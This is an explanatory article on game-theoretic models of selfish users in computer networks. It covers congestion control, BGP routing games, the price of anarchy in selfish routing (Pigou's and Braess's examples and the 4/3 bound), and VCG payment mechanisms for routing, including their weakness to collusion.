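# Game-theoretic models of self-interested network users and the assumptions behind them

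## Shared networks as games, and what the models assume

Game-theoretic models of computer networks describe mathematically how users behave when they share links and equipment and each pursues their own interest. Such a user may send data faster than is good for everyone else, refuse to relay other people's traffic, or overstate the cost of carrying it. Game theory predicts which combination of choices self-interested users will settle on. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, looks for rules or payments that make the self-interested choice also the cooperative one. Network researchers have drawn on these ideas since the 1980s.

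### Where network users depend on one another

Data crosses the Internet in packets, small chunks that routers forward one at a time. When packets arrive faster than a link can carry them, they wait in a queue, and once the queue is full, the router discards new arrivals. Philip, Seshan and colleagues explain in *Congestion Safety Audits for Internet Services* that most Internet providers serve this queue in order of arrival. On an overloaded link, a user who sends two packets a second therefore gets twice the throughput of a user who sends one.

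Congestion control keeps the shares from drifting further apart. It is the algorithm by which a sender adjusts its rate to signs of an overloaded link, such as a lost packet. In older designs, each device along the path regulated traffic with its neighbour. Huston (2025) points out in *Congestion Control at IETF 123* that the Internet instead uses a single control loop between the source and destination computers. Restraint therefore depends on the senders, and some show little. Philip and colleagues found that the file-sharing service Mega dominates the links it uses, partly because it opens several connections to transfer one file. If no sender held back, the outcome could be far worse than unequal shares. *Congestion Control in IP/TCP Internetworks* (1984) contains an early description of congestion collapse, a stable condition in which senders transmit every packet several times and useful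 throughput falls to a small fraction of normal.

Beyond the first link, traffic usually crosses several independently run provider networks, known as autonomous systems. APNIC's *BGP in 2025* (2026), an annual survey from the Internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, counts about 77,900 autonomous systems, some 11,400 of which carry traffic between other networks. Autonomous systems learn routes through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Each network tells its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach. If a neighbour prefers the new route to those it already has, it adopts the route and announces it onward with itself as the next step.

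A network can also serve its own interests by announcing many small blocks of addresses instead of one large block. This lets it steer its incoming traffic and cut its own costs, but routers all over the world then need memory for the extra entries. More than half of the roughly 1.05 million entries in the routing table at the start of 2026 were subdivisions of this kind. APNIC calls this a tragedy of the commons, the economist's term for a free resource that people overuse because each bears only part of the harm.

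In peer-to-peer networks, the users' own computers store the files, answer searches and pass messages along. *Rationality and Self-Interest in Peer to Peer Networks* (Shneidman and Parkes, 2003) cites a study of the file-sharing network Gnutella in which about 70% of participants took files without contributing. This dependence on users is even clearer in multi-hop wireless networks, where a message reaches a distant device only if the devices in between relay it, which drains their batteries.

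### A forwarding game for two devices

*Game Theory in Wireless Networks* (Felegyhazi and Hubaux, 2006) reduces the wireless case to two devices, each with one packet to send and each able to reach its receiver only through the other. A delivered packet is worth 1 to its sender. Relaying the other device's packet uses energy and computation, which lowers a device's payoff by c, where c is positive and much smaller than 1. The devices choose simultaneously whether to relay, and the game is played only once.

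A game consists of players, strategies and utilities. The players are the decision makers, here the two devices (the model treats a device and its owner as one). A strategy is a course of action open to a player, here forwarding the other's packet or dropping it. A utility, or payoff, is a number measuring how good an outcome is for a player, and the game specifies one for each player under every combination of strategies. In each cell below, the first number is device 1's utility and the second is device 2's.

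| | Device 2 forwards | Device 2 drops |
|---|---|---|
| Device 1 forwards | 1 − c, 1 − c | −c, 1 |
| Device 1 drops | 1, −c | 0, 0 |

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest utility against a particular choice by the others. If device 2 forwards, device 1 gets 1 − c by forwarding and 1 by dropping. If device 2 drops, device 1 gets −c by forwarding and 0 by dropping. Dropping is device 1's best response in both cases, by a margin of c, so it is a dominant strategy, meaning one that is at least as good as any other whatever the other players do. The same holds for device 2, so both devices drop and get nothing, although each would have got 1 − c if both had forwarded. With c at 0.1, each device saves 0.1 and forgoes a delivery worth 1. This game has the structure of the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game in the field.

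A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. In symbols, the strategies s* form an equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative strategy sᵢ,

uᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ*) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ*),

where uᵢ is player i's utility and s₋ᵢ* stands for the strategies of everyone else. Mutual dropping passes this test. Mutual forwarding fails it, since either device would gain c by switching. An equilibrium can therefore be bad for everybody, and researchers measure how bad with the price of anarchy, the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest achievable total cost.

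Most games have no dominant strategies, and some have several equilibria. Suppose the two devices share a radio channel instead, that transmitting costs c, and that simultaneous transmissions destroy each other. Each device wants to transmit exactly when the other is silent. Two equilibria use pure strategies, meaning definite choices, with one device transmitting and the other staying silent. The third uses mixed strategies, in which players choose at random with set probabilities. Each device transmits with probability 1 − c, so a transmission gets through with probability c. The expected value of transmitting therefore equals its cost, and neither device can do better by changing its probability of transmitting.

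A game may also have no equilibrium in pure strategies, and BGP provides an example. *Network Games* (Godfrey, 2018) treats provider networks as players, routes as strategies and each network's ranking of routes as its utility. Suppose networks A, B and C each have a direct link to a destination. A prefers to route through C, C through B, and B through A, but each detour is available only while the neighbour uses its own direct link. If A goes direct, B routes through A. That removes C's detour, so C goes direct, and A then wants to route through C. If A instead starts by routing through C, C must be going direct, so B cannot be, because C would then prefer to route through B. But B's only alternative to its direct link is to route through A, which requires A to go direct. No combination of routes satisfies all three networks, and they can keep switching indefinitely.

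### Mechanism design

In the forwarding game both devices know the cost c. Someone who wants to pay for relaying usually does not know what it costs each relay, and has to ask. Nisan and Ronen (2001), in *Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, set out the problem in a form that much later network research adopted. Each player i has a type tᵢ, a piece of private information such as the true cost of carrying a packet. The player submits a report, which may be false. A mechanism is a rule that turns all the reports into an outcome o, for instance the path that a packet will take, and a payment pᵢ to each player (a negative payment is a charge). The player's utility is

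uᵢ = vᵢ(tᵢ, o) + pᵢ,

where the valuation vᵢ is what the outcome itself is worth to a player of that type. For a relay it is minus the true cost if the path uses the relay, and zero otherwise. Economists call this form quasi-linear: utility is the value of the outcome plus money received, with money worth the same to everyone at every level. It lets a designer offset a cost of 3 with a payment of 3, whoever bears the cost.

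A mechanism is strategy-proof if honest reporting is a dominant strategy. Paying each relay whatever it reports does not qualify, because a relay with a cost of 3 that expects to win the job at 5 will report 5. A fixed price is strategy-proof. Suppose the designer hires any relay that reports a cost of 5 or less and pays it 5. A relay with a true cost of 3 earns 2 by reporting honestly, and exaggerating could only lose it the job. A relay with a true cost of 7 earns nothing by reporting honestly and would lose 2 by reporting 5 or less. Lying therefore never helps a relay, whatever the others report. However, a fixed price does not single out the cheapest relay. A mechanism that does so and keeps reports honest must base payments on what the other relays report.

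The revelation principle justifies considering only mechanisms that ask for types outright. If players have dominant strategies in some more complicated mechanism, the designer can build a new one that asks for their types and then carries out each player's dominant strategy for them. Honest reporting is dominant in the new mechanism, and the outcome is the same.

A weaker standard requires only that honesty be a player's best choice on average, given what they expect the others' types to be. It assumes a common prior, meaning that all players and the designer share one probability distribution over everyone's types. Under either standard, somebody has to collect the reports and compute the result. Shneidman and Parkes note that the classical theory gives this job to an obedient centre, which is hard to find in a peer-to-peer network because any computer that offers to do the calculation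 may have a stake in the result.

### How the approach reached network research

The idea that congestion is a game goes back at least to *On Packet Switches With Infinite Storage* (Nagle, 1985), a memo to fellow Internet engineers. Nagle observed that a first-come, first-served queue gives the most capacity to whoever sends the most packets, so each computer's best strategy is a poor one for the network. He thought that appeals to cooperation tend to fail as the number of players grows, and that orders are hard to enforce when good behaviour is hard to define. He proposed changing the rules through fair queueing, in which a switch keeps a separate queue for each source and takes one packet from each in turn. A sender then gains nothing by flooding the switch, and its best strategy is to keep exactly one packet waiting.

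Economic theory arrived in earnest over the following decade. Several papers from the late 1980s on worked out the Nash equilibria of ordinary first-come queues, and Cocchi, Shenker and colleagues (1993), in *Pricing in Computer Networks*, borrowed from economics to study how networks with several classes of service should charge for them. Shenker, in *Making Greed Work in Networks* (1995), then asked which queueing rule a designer should choose if users are selfish. In his model each user picks a sending rate rᵢ and experiences an average queue of cᵢ packets. The user's utility is private; it rises with the rate and falls with the queue. With the switch's capacity set to 1, a first-come queue gives

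cᵢ = rᵢ / (1 − Σⱼ rⱼ).

The sum covers all users, so a user who sends faster lengthens everyone's queue but considers only the effect on their own. The resulting equilibria are never efficient, because another allocation would always make some user better off and none worse off.

Shenker's alternative, Fair Share, ranks traffic by priority. The top class takes the same amount of traffic from every user, equal to the slowest user's whole rate. The next class takes a further equal amount from everyone who sends more than that, and so on. A user's queue therefore depends only on the traffic of users who send no faster than that user. Fair Share always has exactly one equilibrium, in which no user would prefer another's combination of rate and queue. It does not guarantee efficiency, and Shenker proved that no rule in the broad class he studied can guarantee it for every set of users.

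Theoretical computer scientists took up the subject at the end of the 1990s. *Worst-case Equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 1999) proposed comparing the worst equilibrium with the social optimum, and Nisan and Ronen presented the first version of their work the same year. Papadimitriou's conference paper "Algorithms, Games and the Internet" followed in 2001. By 2003, Shneidman and Parkes were urging designers of peer-to-peer systems to plan for self-interested users from the start.

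### The standard assumptions

Six assumptions recur in this literature. Few models need all of them, and different claims depend on different ones.

1. Known game structure. Every player knows who the others are, what they can do, and what each combination of choices would give everyone. The prediction that users will reason their way straight to a Nash equilibrium rests on this. Where types are private, Bauer, Faratin and Beverly, in *Assessing the assumptions underlying mechanism design for the Internet*, list what must still be common knowledge: the possible types, their probabilities and the form of the utility functions. Mechanisms in which honesty is best only on average depend on those probabilities. Users of a strategy-proof mechanism can ignore them, because their best report is the same whatever the others' types.

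2. Exact optimization. Christin, Grossklags and Chuang (2004), in *Near rationality and competitive equilibria in networked systems*, describe the player that most network models presuppose as infallible. Such a player makes no errors, has unlimited computing ability and never settles for a choice that is almost the best. Nash equilibrium as a forecast of behaviour rests on this, and so does the expectation that people facing a strategy-proof mechanism will in fact report honestly. An ε-equilibrium loosens the requirement, since it asks only that no player could gain more than ε by changing their own strategy.

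3. A known form of utility. The modeller knows what kind of thing users care about, even if the strength of each user's preference is private. In routing models it is usually delay, and in Shenker's model it is sending rate and queue length. Bounds on the price of anarchy hold for whichever cost the modeller has chosen to add up. Proofs that a payment scheme is strategy-proof typically rely on quasi-linear utility.

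4. One-shot play. The players meet once, or act as if they did. The conclusion that both devices must drop each other's packets depends on this, because repetition can make forwarding an equilibrium as well. Proofs that a mechanism is strategy-proof also usually cover a single round.

5. No collusion. The definitions of Nash equilibrium and dominant strategy both consider a change by one player at a time. A claim that an equilibrium is stable, or that honest reporting is optimal, therefore does not automatically extend to a group that coordinates its moves and shares the gains. That takes a separate proof, which Shenker and the economist Hervé Moulin supplied for the equilibria of Fair Share.

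6. Persistent identities. Each player has one identity and keeps it. The equal shares of fair queueing depend on this: as Nagle noted, a computer that sends under many false addresses receives a turn for each. Schemes that pay every relay separately need it too, as do schemes that refuse service to known free riders, who could otherwise come back under a new name.

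## How much selfish routing can cost in the worst case

Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou applied their ratio to a small network of parallel links of equal speed that join one source to one destination. Each user puts a fixed amount of traffic on a single link and waits until that link has carried everything on it. The ratio compares outcomes by the load on the busiest link. Suppose two users with one unit each choose between two links by tossing a coin, which is a Nash equilibrium. Half the time they choose the same link, which then carries 2 units; otherwise each link carries 1. The busiest link carries 1.5 units on average, compared with 1 if the users always took separate links. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proved that 3/2 is the worst ratio for two equal links, however many users share them. With m links, the worst ratio grows at least in proportion to log m / log log m.

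In *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) studied how much selfish routing can increase total delay in networks of any shape, assuming a very large number of users who each send a tiny share of the traffic. Their best-known result is that if delay on every link rises linearly with load, total delay under selfish routing is at most a third above the minimum possible.

### The routing game

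The network consists of nodes and one-way links. Traffic flows at a fixed rate between each source and its destination, and it can divide among all the routes that connect them. Each link has a delay function c(x), the time traffic spends on the link when its load is x. The function is continuous and never falls as the load rises. A route's delay is the sum of the delays on its links, and the total delay is the sum of x·c(x) over all links in the network.

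Each user controls a negligible share of the traffic, like one car in a city, so a single user who switches routes does not change any delays. At a Nash equilibrium, all routes in use between a given source and destination are therefore equally fast, and no unused route is faster. The transport researcher John Wardrop formulated this condition in 1952. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten showed in 1956 that such an equilibrium always exists and that all equilibria of a given network have the same total delay. The price of anarchy therefore does not depend on which equilibrium the users reach.

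A routing protocol produces the same equilibrium as self-interested users choosing their own routes if it sends traffic along the path with the least current delay. Roughgarden and Tardos credit this observation to Eric Friedman.

### Pigou's two links and Braess's extra link

Two small examples show most of what can go wrong with selfish routing. *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2007) traces one to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920 and the other to Dietrich Braess in 1968.

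In Pigou's example, one unit of traffic travels from a source to a destination over two parallel links. The upper link always takes 1 unit of time, and the lower link takes x, where x is the share of the traffic that uses it. The lower link is therefore never slower than the upper one, and it is faster unless all the traffic uses it. In equilibrium, everyone takes the lower link and has a travel time of 1.

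A planner who sends x over the lower link and 1 − x over the upper link gets a total delay of x² + (1 − x). This is smallest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. Half of the users then have a delay of 1, as before, and the other half have a delay of 1/2. The price of anarchy is 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3.

The planner and the users disagree because of what one more user does to the rest. A little extra traffic on a link with load x raises total delay, per unit added, by

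c(x) + x·c′(x),

where c′(x) is the rate at which delay rises with load. The first term is the newcomers' own delay, and the second is the extra delay for everyone already on the link. Selfish users consider only the first. On Pigou's crowded lower link both terms equal 1, so an extra unit of traffic adds delay at a rate of 2 there and at a rate of only 1 on the empty upper link.

Braess's network has two routes with two links each. On the upper route, the first link's delay equals its load x, and the second link's delay is always 1. The lower route has the same kinds of link in the opposite order. One unit of traffic splits evenly, and everyone's delay is 1/2 + 1 = 1.5, which is also the best a planner could do.

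Now someone adds a link with zero delay from the midpoint of the upper route to the midpoint of the lower one. This opens a third route over both of the load-dependent links. While traffic still splits evenly, the new route takes 1/2 + 0 + 1/2 = 1, so users move to it. They keep moving until all of them are on it, each with a delay of 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. No user gains by switching back, because either of the old routes now also takes 1 + 1 = 2. The new link has raised everyone's delay from 1.5 to 2.

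The effect can occur without decision makers. In 1991 Cohen and Horowitz described a weight, hung from springs and strings, that rises when someone cuts one of the taut strings. Force corresponds to traffic, and length corresponds to delay.

Braess's paradox can be much more severe with other delay functions. Roughgarden's survey describes networks with a single source and destination in which removing k links makes everyone k + 1 times as fast, which is the most that removing k links can achieve in such a network. With delays of the form ax + b, the gain is never more than a factor of 4/3. Even in this simple case, no efficient algorithm for choosing which links to remove can guarantee a better result than leaving the whole network in place, unless P = NP, which would mean that many problems thought to be intractable have fast solutions.

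### Why the loss is at most a third

Suppose every link has a delay of the form ax + b, where a and b are nonnegative and may differ from link to link. Let x be a link's load in equilibrium and y its load under the routing with the least total delay. Let E and O be the total delays of these two routings, respectively. The following short proof is a version of one by Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses in *A Geometric Approach to the Price of Anarchy in Nonatomic Congestion Games*.

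First, freeze every link's delay at its equilibrium value. All traffic is already on a route that is fastest at those delays, so moving it to the optimal routes cannot reduce the total as long as the delays stay frozen:

E = Σ (ax + b)x ≤ Σ (ax + b)y.

Next, compare the frozen delays with the delays that the optimal routing would really cause. On every single link,

(ax + b)y ≤ (ay + b)y + (ax + b)x/4.

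To see why, we can subtract (ay + b)y from the left-hand side, which leaves a(x − y)y. For a given x, this is largest when y = x/2, where it equals ax²/4, which is at most (ax + b)x/4.

Summing this inequality over all links gives E ≤ O + E/4, which means E is at most 4/3 of O. In Pigou's example every step holds with equality, so no smaller bound is possible.

The calculation does not depend on the number of links. The network's shape matters only in the first step, which holds for any network. The second step considers each link separately, and the fraction 1/4 depends only on the form of the link's delay function. If each link's error is at most a quarter of its own equilibrium delay, the errors add up to at most a quarter of the total equilibrium delay.

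The original argument by Roughgarden and Tardos was longer and applied only to straight-line delays. They showed that halving every load in an equilibrium gives the optimal routing for half the traffic, with a total delay of at least E/4, and that routing the other half adds at least E/2. Roughgarden (2002), in *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology*, then extended the result to nearly all delay functions of practical interest. If links with constant delay are available, two-link networks like Pigou's can come arbitrarily close to the worst ratio possible in any network, so a simple layout does not improve the worst case.

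### Steeper delays

For other delay functions, the fraction 1/4 gives way to a number β, the largest possible value of

(c(x) − c(y))y / (c(x)x).

The rest of the proof stays the same, so the price of anarchy is at most 1/(1 − β). The worst cases for polynomials with no negative coefficients are as follows.

| Delay function | Worst-case price of anarchy |
|---|---|
| Straight line, ax + b | 1.333 |
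| Quadratic | 1.626 |
| Cubic | 1.896 |
| Quartic | 2.151 |
| Polynomial of degree p, for large p | grows in proportion to p / ln p |

The quartic case matters in practice because transport engineers commonly use such functions for roads.

Changing the lower link's delay in Pigou's example from x to x¹⁰⁰ shows where the growth comes from. Everyone still uses the lower link in equilibrium, with a delay of 1. Each user adds greatly to the others' total delay but would gain nothing by switching to the upper link. A planner who diverts only about 4.5% of the traffic to the upper link cuts the delay on the lower link to about 0.01 and the average over all users to about 0.055. The average delay under selfish routing is therefore about 18 times the optimum, and this ratio grows without limit as the power increases.

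Links that carry packets behave like this when they are nearly full. In a standard model of a queue, a link with capacity u and load x has an average delay of 1/(u − x), the same law that underlies the first-come queue in Shenker's model. Delay barely reacts to load on a quiet link and grows without limit as the load approaches capacity. Roughgarden's bound for this case depends on R, the total traffic in the network, and on u, now the capacity of the smallest link, with R below u:

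½ (1 + √(u / (u − R))).

The price of anarchy is at most 1.21 if the total traffic would fill half of the smallest link, 2.08 if it would fill 90%, and 5.5 if it would fill 99%. This bound grows without limit as the total traffic approaches that link's capacity.

### Selfish routing against twice the traffic

Roughgarden and Tardos also proved that the total delay of selfish routing is never more than that of optimal routing with twice as much traffic between each source and destination. This holds for every delay function in the model, however steep.

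The proof again uses delays frozen at their equilibrium values, c(x). Let D be the total delay of some routing of the doubled traffic, with load y on each link. At the frozen delays, no unit of this traffic can travel faster than its counterpart in the equilibrium, and there are twice as many units, so Σ c(x)y is at least 2E. On each link, c(x)y is also at most c(y)y + c(x)x, because c(x)y ≤ c(x)x when y ≤ x, and c(x)y ≤ c(y)y when y > x, since delay never falls as load rises. Summing over the links gives 2E ≤ D + E, so E ≤ D.

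The theorem compares total delays, and D covers twice as many users as E, so the average delay in the optimally routed, doubled traffic can be as low as half that of the selfish users. The two-link example comes close to this when delays are steep. For delays of the form ax + b, Correa and colleagues show that the theorem holds with 25% more traffic instead of 100%.

For the queueing delay 1/(u − x), the theorem has an equivalent form that is easier to apply. If an operator doubles the capacity of every link, selfish routing on the new network causes no more total delay than optimal routing would have on the old one. Roughgarden (2016), in *Over-Provisioning and Atomic Selfish Routing*, treats this result and the bound for partly filled links as arguments for the common practice of building networks with spare capacity.

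### What the theorems take for granted

The model assumes that users see current delays and that their routes respond to them. Wolff (2003), in *Selfish routing*, a discussion on a mailing list for North American network operators, quotes Mike Lloyd's objection that the model needs routing to react promptly to congestion, which much of the Internet did not do automatically. Small errors in perceiving delays have a limited effect. Roughgarden and Tardos showed that if users notice that a route is slower only when its delay exceeds another's by more than a fraction ε, the comparison with twice the traffic still holds up to a factor of (1 + ε)/(1 − ε), or about 1.22 if ε is 10%.

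The 4/3 bound also assumes that users care only about delay, so it does not apply to a provider network that ranks routes by what its neighbours charge.

The bounds also assume that traffic has reached equilibrium. The proofs do not show how users get there, although later work proved similar bounds for users who keep learning and never settle.

Finally, each user has to be small. If a few large users can divide their traffic among several routes, the comparison with twice the traffic still holds under a mild condition on the delay functions. It fails if each of them must put all their traffic on one route. Roughgarden and Tardos constructed a network for two such users in which the optimal total delay is below 4 but the total in one equilibrium can be arbitrarily large. Its links have queueing delays, and a second user adding a whole unit of traffic pushes a link almost to its capacity.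 With delays of the form ax + b, the worst ratio is still finite, but it rises from 4/3 to 5/2. *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing* (Benita, Bilò and colleagues, 2020) credits this result to Christodoulou and Koutsoupias.

### Why 4/3 is not a typical loss

For delays of the form ax + b, selfish routing makes delays at most a third longer than the best possible routing would. Lloyd (2003), who complained in the same *Selfish routing* discussion that reports of Roughgarden's work tended to get it backwards, wrote that the best possible routing in the model is between 0% and 25% better than the selfish result. Both percentages describe the same limit, since going from 3/4 to 1 is an increase of a third and going from 1 to 3/4 is a cut of a quarter. People often take the bound to mean that selfish routing makes networks a third slower, but it does not estimate the loss in any particular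 network, and it does not cover links with steeper delays.

Pigou's network reaches the worst-case ratio at only one volume of traffic. Suppose the volume is r instead of 1. Up to r = 1/2, the planner also puts everyone on the lower link, so selfish routing adds no delay. Above r = 1, the lower link carries 1 unit in equilibrium and the rest takes the upper link, for a total delay of r, while the optimum is r − 1/4. The ratio of equilibrium to optimal delay is 1.125 at r = 3/4, peaks at 1.333 at r = 1, and falls to 1.143 at r = 2 and 1.026 at r = 10. Benita and colleagues cite proofs that the ratio tends to 1 in very light and very heavy traffic for a large class of delay functions. Users barely delay one another when traffic is light, and even a planner can do little to reduce delay when it is heavy.

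At the peak, both of Pigou's links take exactly 1 unit of time, so users are also indifferent between them and could move to the optimal routing without increasing their own travel time. *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (2026) proves that whenever a game with finitely many users attains the worst-case ratio, every user is likewise indifferent between the equilibrium choice and the optimal one. It concludes that these equilibria are probably rare, and that users who choose at random among equally good options may avoid them.

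The examples also need a link whose delay comes almost entirely from congestion. The equilibrium is optimal if every link has a delay of the form ax, with no fixed part, and the loss is small if the fixed part is large. Correa and colleagues considered networks in which congestion at most doubles the delay on any link, which seemed to be true of travel times in American cities. The ceiling then drops from 1.333 to 1.143 for straight-line delays and from 2.151 to 1.365 for quartic ones. They also cite simulations of realistic road networks, where the largest ratio was 1.15.

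Benita and colleagues object to Pigou's network for a related reason. Its lower link takes no time without traffic, so the upper route is infinitely longer by comparison, and real travellers would not consider such a detour. If users consider only routes that would take at most twice as long as the shortest one on an empty network, the worst case for quartic delays is 1.699, or 1.365 if the routes share no intermediate points. Under this restriction, the layout of the network does affect the worst case.

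## Payments that make honest cost reports optimal

The routing game leaves out the owners of the links and relays, whose costs are private. A fixed price gives them no reason to misreport their costs, but it does not identify the cheapest relay. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism makes honest reports optimal and also selects the cheapest relay. It developed from papers by the economists Vickrey (1961), Clarke (1971) and Groves (1973), and Nisan and Ronen applied it to choosing a path through a network.

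### A price that depends on the other relays

Suppose a sender can reach a destination by two paths. One goes through relays A and B, whose true costs are 2 and 3. The other goes through relay C, whose true cost is 9. Every relay reports its cost to the mechanism, which sends the packet along the path with the lowest reported total. Each relay on that path receives its reported cost plus the amount by which the best path without it would cost more. Relays off the path receive nothing.

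| Relay | True cost | Payment if all are honest | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 + (9 − 5) = 6 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 3 + (9 − 5) = 7 | 4 |
| C | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The sender pays 13 for a path with a true cost of 5.

A's own report cancels out of the payment A receives for carrying the packet. If A reports a, the path through A and B has a reported total of a + 3, and A receives a + 9 − (a + 3) = 6, which depends only on the reports of B and C. A's report only determines whether A gets the job, which it does if a is below 6. In effect, A faces a take-it-or-leave-it offer of 6. Reporting 5 instead of 2 changes nothing for A, and reporting 7 loses the job and the profit of 4. If A's true cost were 8, an honest report would send the packet through C. A could get the job only by reporting less than 6, and would then lose 2.

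The same argument works for any relay in any network. Let d be the lowest total reported cost of any path that avoids the relay, and let r be the lowest total reported cost of the other relays on any path through it. The relay gets the job if it reports less than d − r, and it is then paid d − r. The job is profitable exactly when the relay's true cost is less than d − r, which is also when an honest report wins it. Neither d nor r depends on the relay's own report, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

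No other payment makes honest reports optimal if the mechanism must always choose the cheapest path and pay nothing to unused relays. If the payment varied with the winner's own report, the winner would submit whichever report paid the most. If A instead received a flat 5 and its true cost was 5.5, it would overstate its cost to avoid being chosen, even though its path was the cheapest. With a flat payment of 7 and a true cost of 6.5, A would understate its cost to win the packet from C, whose path was cheaper.

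### Computing the prices inside the Internet's routing protocol

In *A BGP-based Mechanism for Lowest-Cost Routing* (2002), Feigenbaum, Papadimitriou and colleagues applied VCG to provider networks. Each provider has a private cost for every packet it carries for others, and the mechanism finds the cheapest path between every pair of providers at once. Under many pricing schemes, a provider could gain by understating its cost, which attracts more traffic, or by overstating it, which can raise the price. Feigenbaum and colleagues proved that VCG is the only strategy-proof scheme that always uses the cheapest paths and pays nothing to providers that carry no traffic for others.

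The resulting price depends on a packet's source and destination, even though the relay's cost does not. In one example, a provider with a cost of 1 receives 3 for relaying a packet from one source and 9 for relaying one from another source to the same destination.

BGP already does much of the necessary work, because providers tell their neighbours which path they use to each destination. The extension adds declared costs and prices to these messages. For every relay on its own path, a provider starts with an infinite price and lowers it whenever a neighbour's message reveals a cheaper way around that relay. If the neighbour's path avoids the relay, the candidate price is

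relay's cost + neighbour's cost + cost of neighbour's path − cost of own path.

If the neighbour's path uses the same relay, the neighbour's price for that relay already reflects the best detour from there. The provider adds to that price the extra cost of going through the neighbour. The lowest candidate is the VCG price. In the network above, the sender learns from C that C reaches the destination directly, at no further cost, so it computes 2 + 9 + 0 − 5 = 6 for A and 3 + 9 + 0 − 5 = 7 for B.

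All messages pass between neighbours, and the routing tables grow only by a constant factor. The number of rounds of messages is at most the length of the longest of the cheapest paths plus that of the longest detour. On a map of the Internet from the time, these lengths were 8 and 11.

Feigenbaum and colleagues acknowledged that the model simplifies how providers behave. Some costs of carrying traffic are administrative and do not rise with each packet. Many providers choose routes by criteria other than cost, and most carry traffic between other networks only for their customers.

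They also left unsolved the problem that the sender, rather than an obedient centre, calculates what it owes and could understate it. If it entered C's cost as 6 instead of 9, it would owe 3 to A and 4 to B, for a total of 7 instead of 13. Providers along the way could also alter the payment records they pass on.

Shneidman and Parkes (2004), in *Specification Faithfulness in Networks with Rational Nodes*, proposed a remedy in which all of a provider's neighbours check its work. The provider forwards the messages it receives to its neighbours, and they repeat its calculations. A provider cannot safely falsify a message, because the neighbour that sent it still has the original. A bank that everyone trusts compares the resulting tables and restarts the calculation if any disagree. Shneidman and Parkes assume that providers badly want the calculation to finish, so a restart punishes them. Once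 traffic is flowing, the bank fines cheats slightly more than they gained.

The guarantee is weaker than that of VCG with an obedient centre. Following the protocol is a provider's best choice whatever the others' costs are, but only if the others follow it too (an ex post Nash equilibrium). The guarantee does not cover collusion, and a provider whose equipment fails may be mistaken for a cheat. The bank does much less than a full centre would, but everyone still has to trust it. Shneidman and Parkes left open how the providers could run the bank themselves.

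### Money, funding and monopolies

For a single packet, the proof's only assumption about a relay's attitude to money is that the relay prefers a job that pays more than its cost to no job, and no job to one that pays less. The assumption of quasi-linear utility matters more when a relay carries many packets and its cost is not monetary. Suppose each packet drains the battery by the same amount, but the owner values extra income less the more they have already earned. The lowest price per packet the owner would accept then rises with the volume of traffic, so a single reported cost cannot describe it.

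Bauer and colleagues point out that even a player who cares about money may accept a loss now for a larger gain later or elsewhere. For example, C could report a cost of 4 and win the packet. It would receive 5, the cost of the path through A and B, and so lose 4, but A and B would earn nothing. A company might do this to drive out competitors.

Someone also has to fund the gap between the payments of 13 and the cost of 5. If the packet is worth 10 to the sender, delivering it creates a net benefit of 5, but the sender would rather not send it than pay 13. The packet is therefore sent only if an outsider contributes at least 3. *Truthful Mechanisms for Secure Communication in Wireless Cooperative System* (2013) reaches a similar result for a VCG-based scheme that pays wireless relays. The payments do not balance, and the designer or a third party has to cover part of them.

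Finally, the formula works only if there is a path around every relay. Without C, every path would go through A, and A could charge any price. Feigenbaum and colleagues therefore required that the network stay connected if any one provider is removed. Only 5,773 of the 9,107 provider networks on their map were in a part of the Internet that met this condition. A network with a single neighbour is never in such a part, because that neighbour has a monopoly on its traffic.

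### The arithmetic of collusion

Suppose C reports 20 instead of 9. C was not going to carry the packet anyway, so it loses nothing. But the best path without A now appears to cost 20, as does the best path without B, so A's payment rises from 6 to 17 and B's from 7 to 18.

This does not contradict the proof, because C gains nothing by lying alone. But A and B together gain 22, and they can give C a share. C's only risk is that it might have won with an honest report. If A and B had cost 12 together, an honest C would have received 12 and made a profit of 3.

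Relays on the same path can also raise each other's payments by understating their costs. B's payment is C's report minus A's report, so each unit that A takes off its report raises B's payment by one unit and leaves A's payment unchanged. B can raise A's payment in the same way.

| Reports of A, B and C | A receives | B receives | Sender pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 9 (honest) | 6 | 7 | 13 |
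| 2, 3, 20 | 17 | 18 | 35 |
| 0, 0, 9 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| 0, 0, 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

If the mechanism cannot verify identities, A can collude with itself by posing as two relays in a row, each with a cost of 1. The path still costs 5 and the detour 9, so each relay receives 1 + 4 = 5, and A collects 10 instead of 6.

*Designing Coalition-Proof Reverse Auctions over Continuous Goods* (2017) discusses both weaknesses, using the purchase of electricity as an example. It concentrates on preventing collusion among bidders who, like C, would lose if they were honest. Whether A, B and C could trust one another to keep such a deal depends largely on whether they meet again.

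*Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025) offers a more reassuring result for auctions that sell several items. It concludes that collusion seriously harms the performance of VCG only when the coalition is large. It measures performance by the total value that bidders get from the items, whatever they pay. By that measure, C's lie does no harm, because the packet still takes the cheapest path, even though the sender's bill nearly triples.

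### How much the sender overpays

The sender can overpay heavily even when every relay is honest. In the example the bill of 13 exceeds not only the true cost of the path but also the cost of the detour. *First-Price Path Auctions* attributes this to the bonus that VCG pays to every relay on the path, where an ordinary auction would pay one winner. If a path with n relays costs P and the best way around each of them costs Q, the sender pays

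P + n(Q − P).

If 100 relays cost 1 each and the detour costs 110, the total payment is 1,100, or 11 times the true cost, even though the detour costs only 10% more. Archer and Tardos drew attention to such cases in *Frugal path mechanisms* (2002) and asked whether another strategy-proof mechanism could avoid them.

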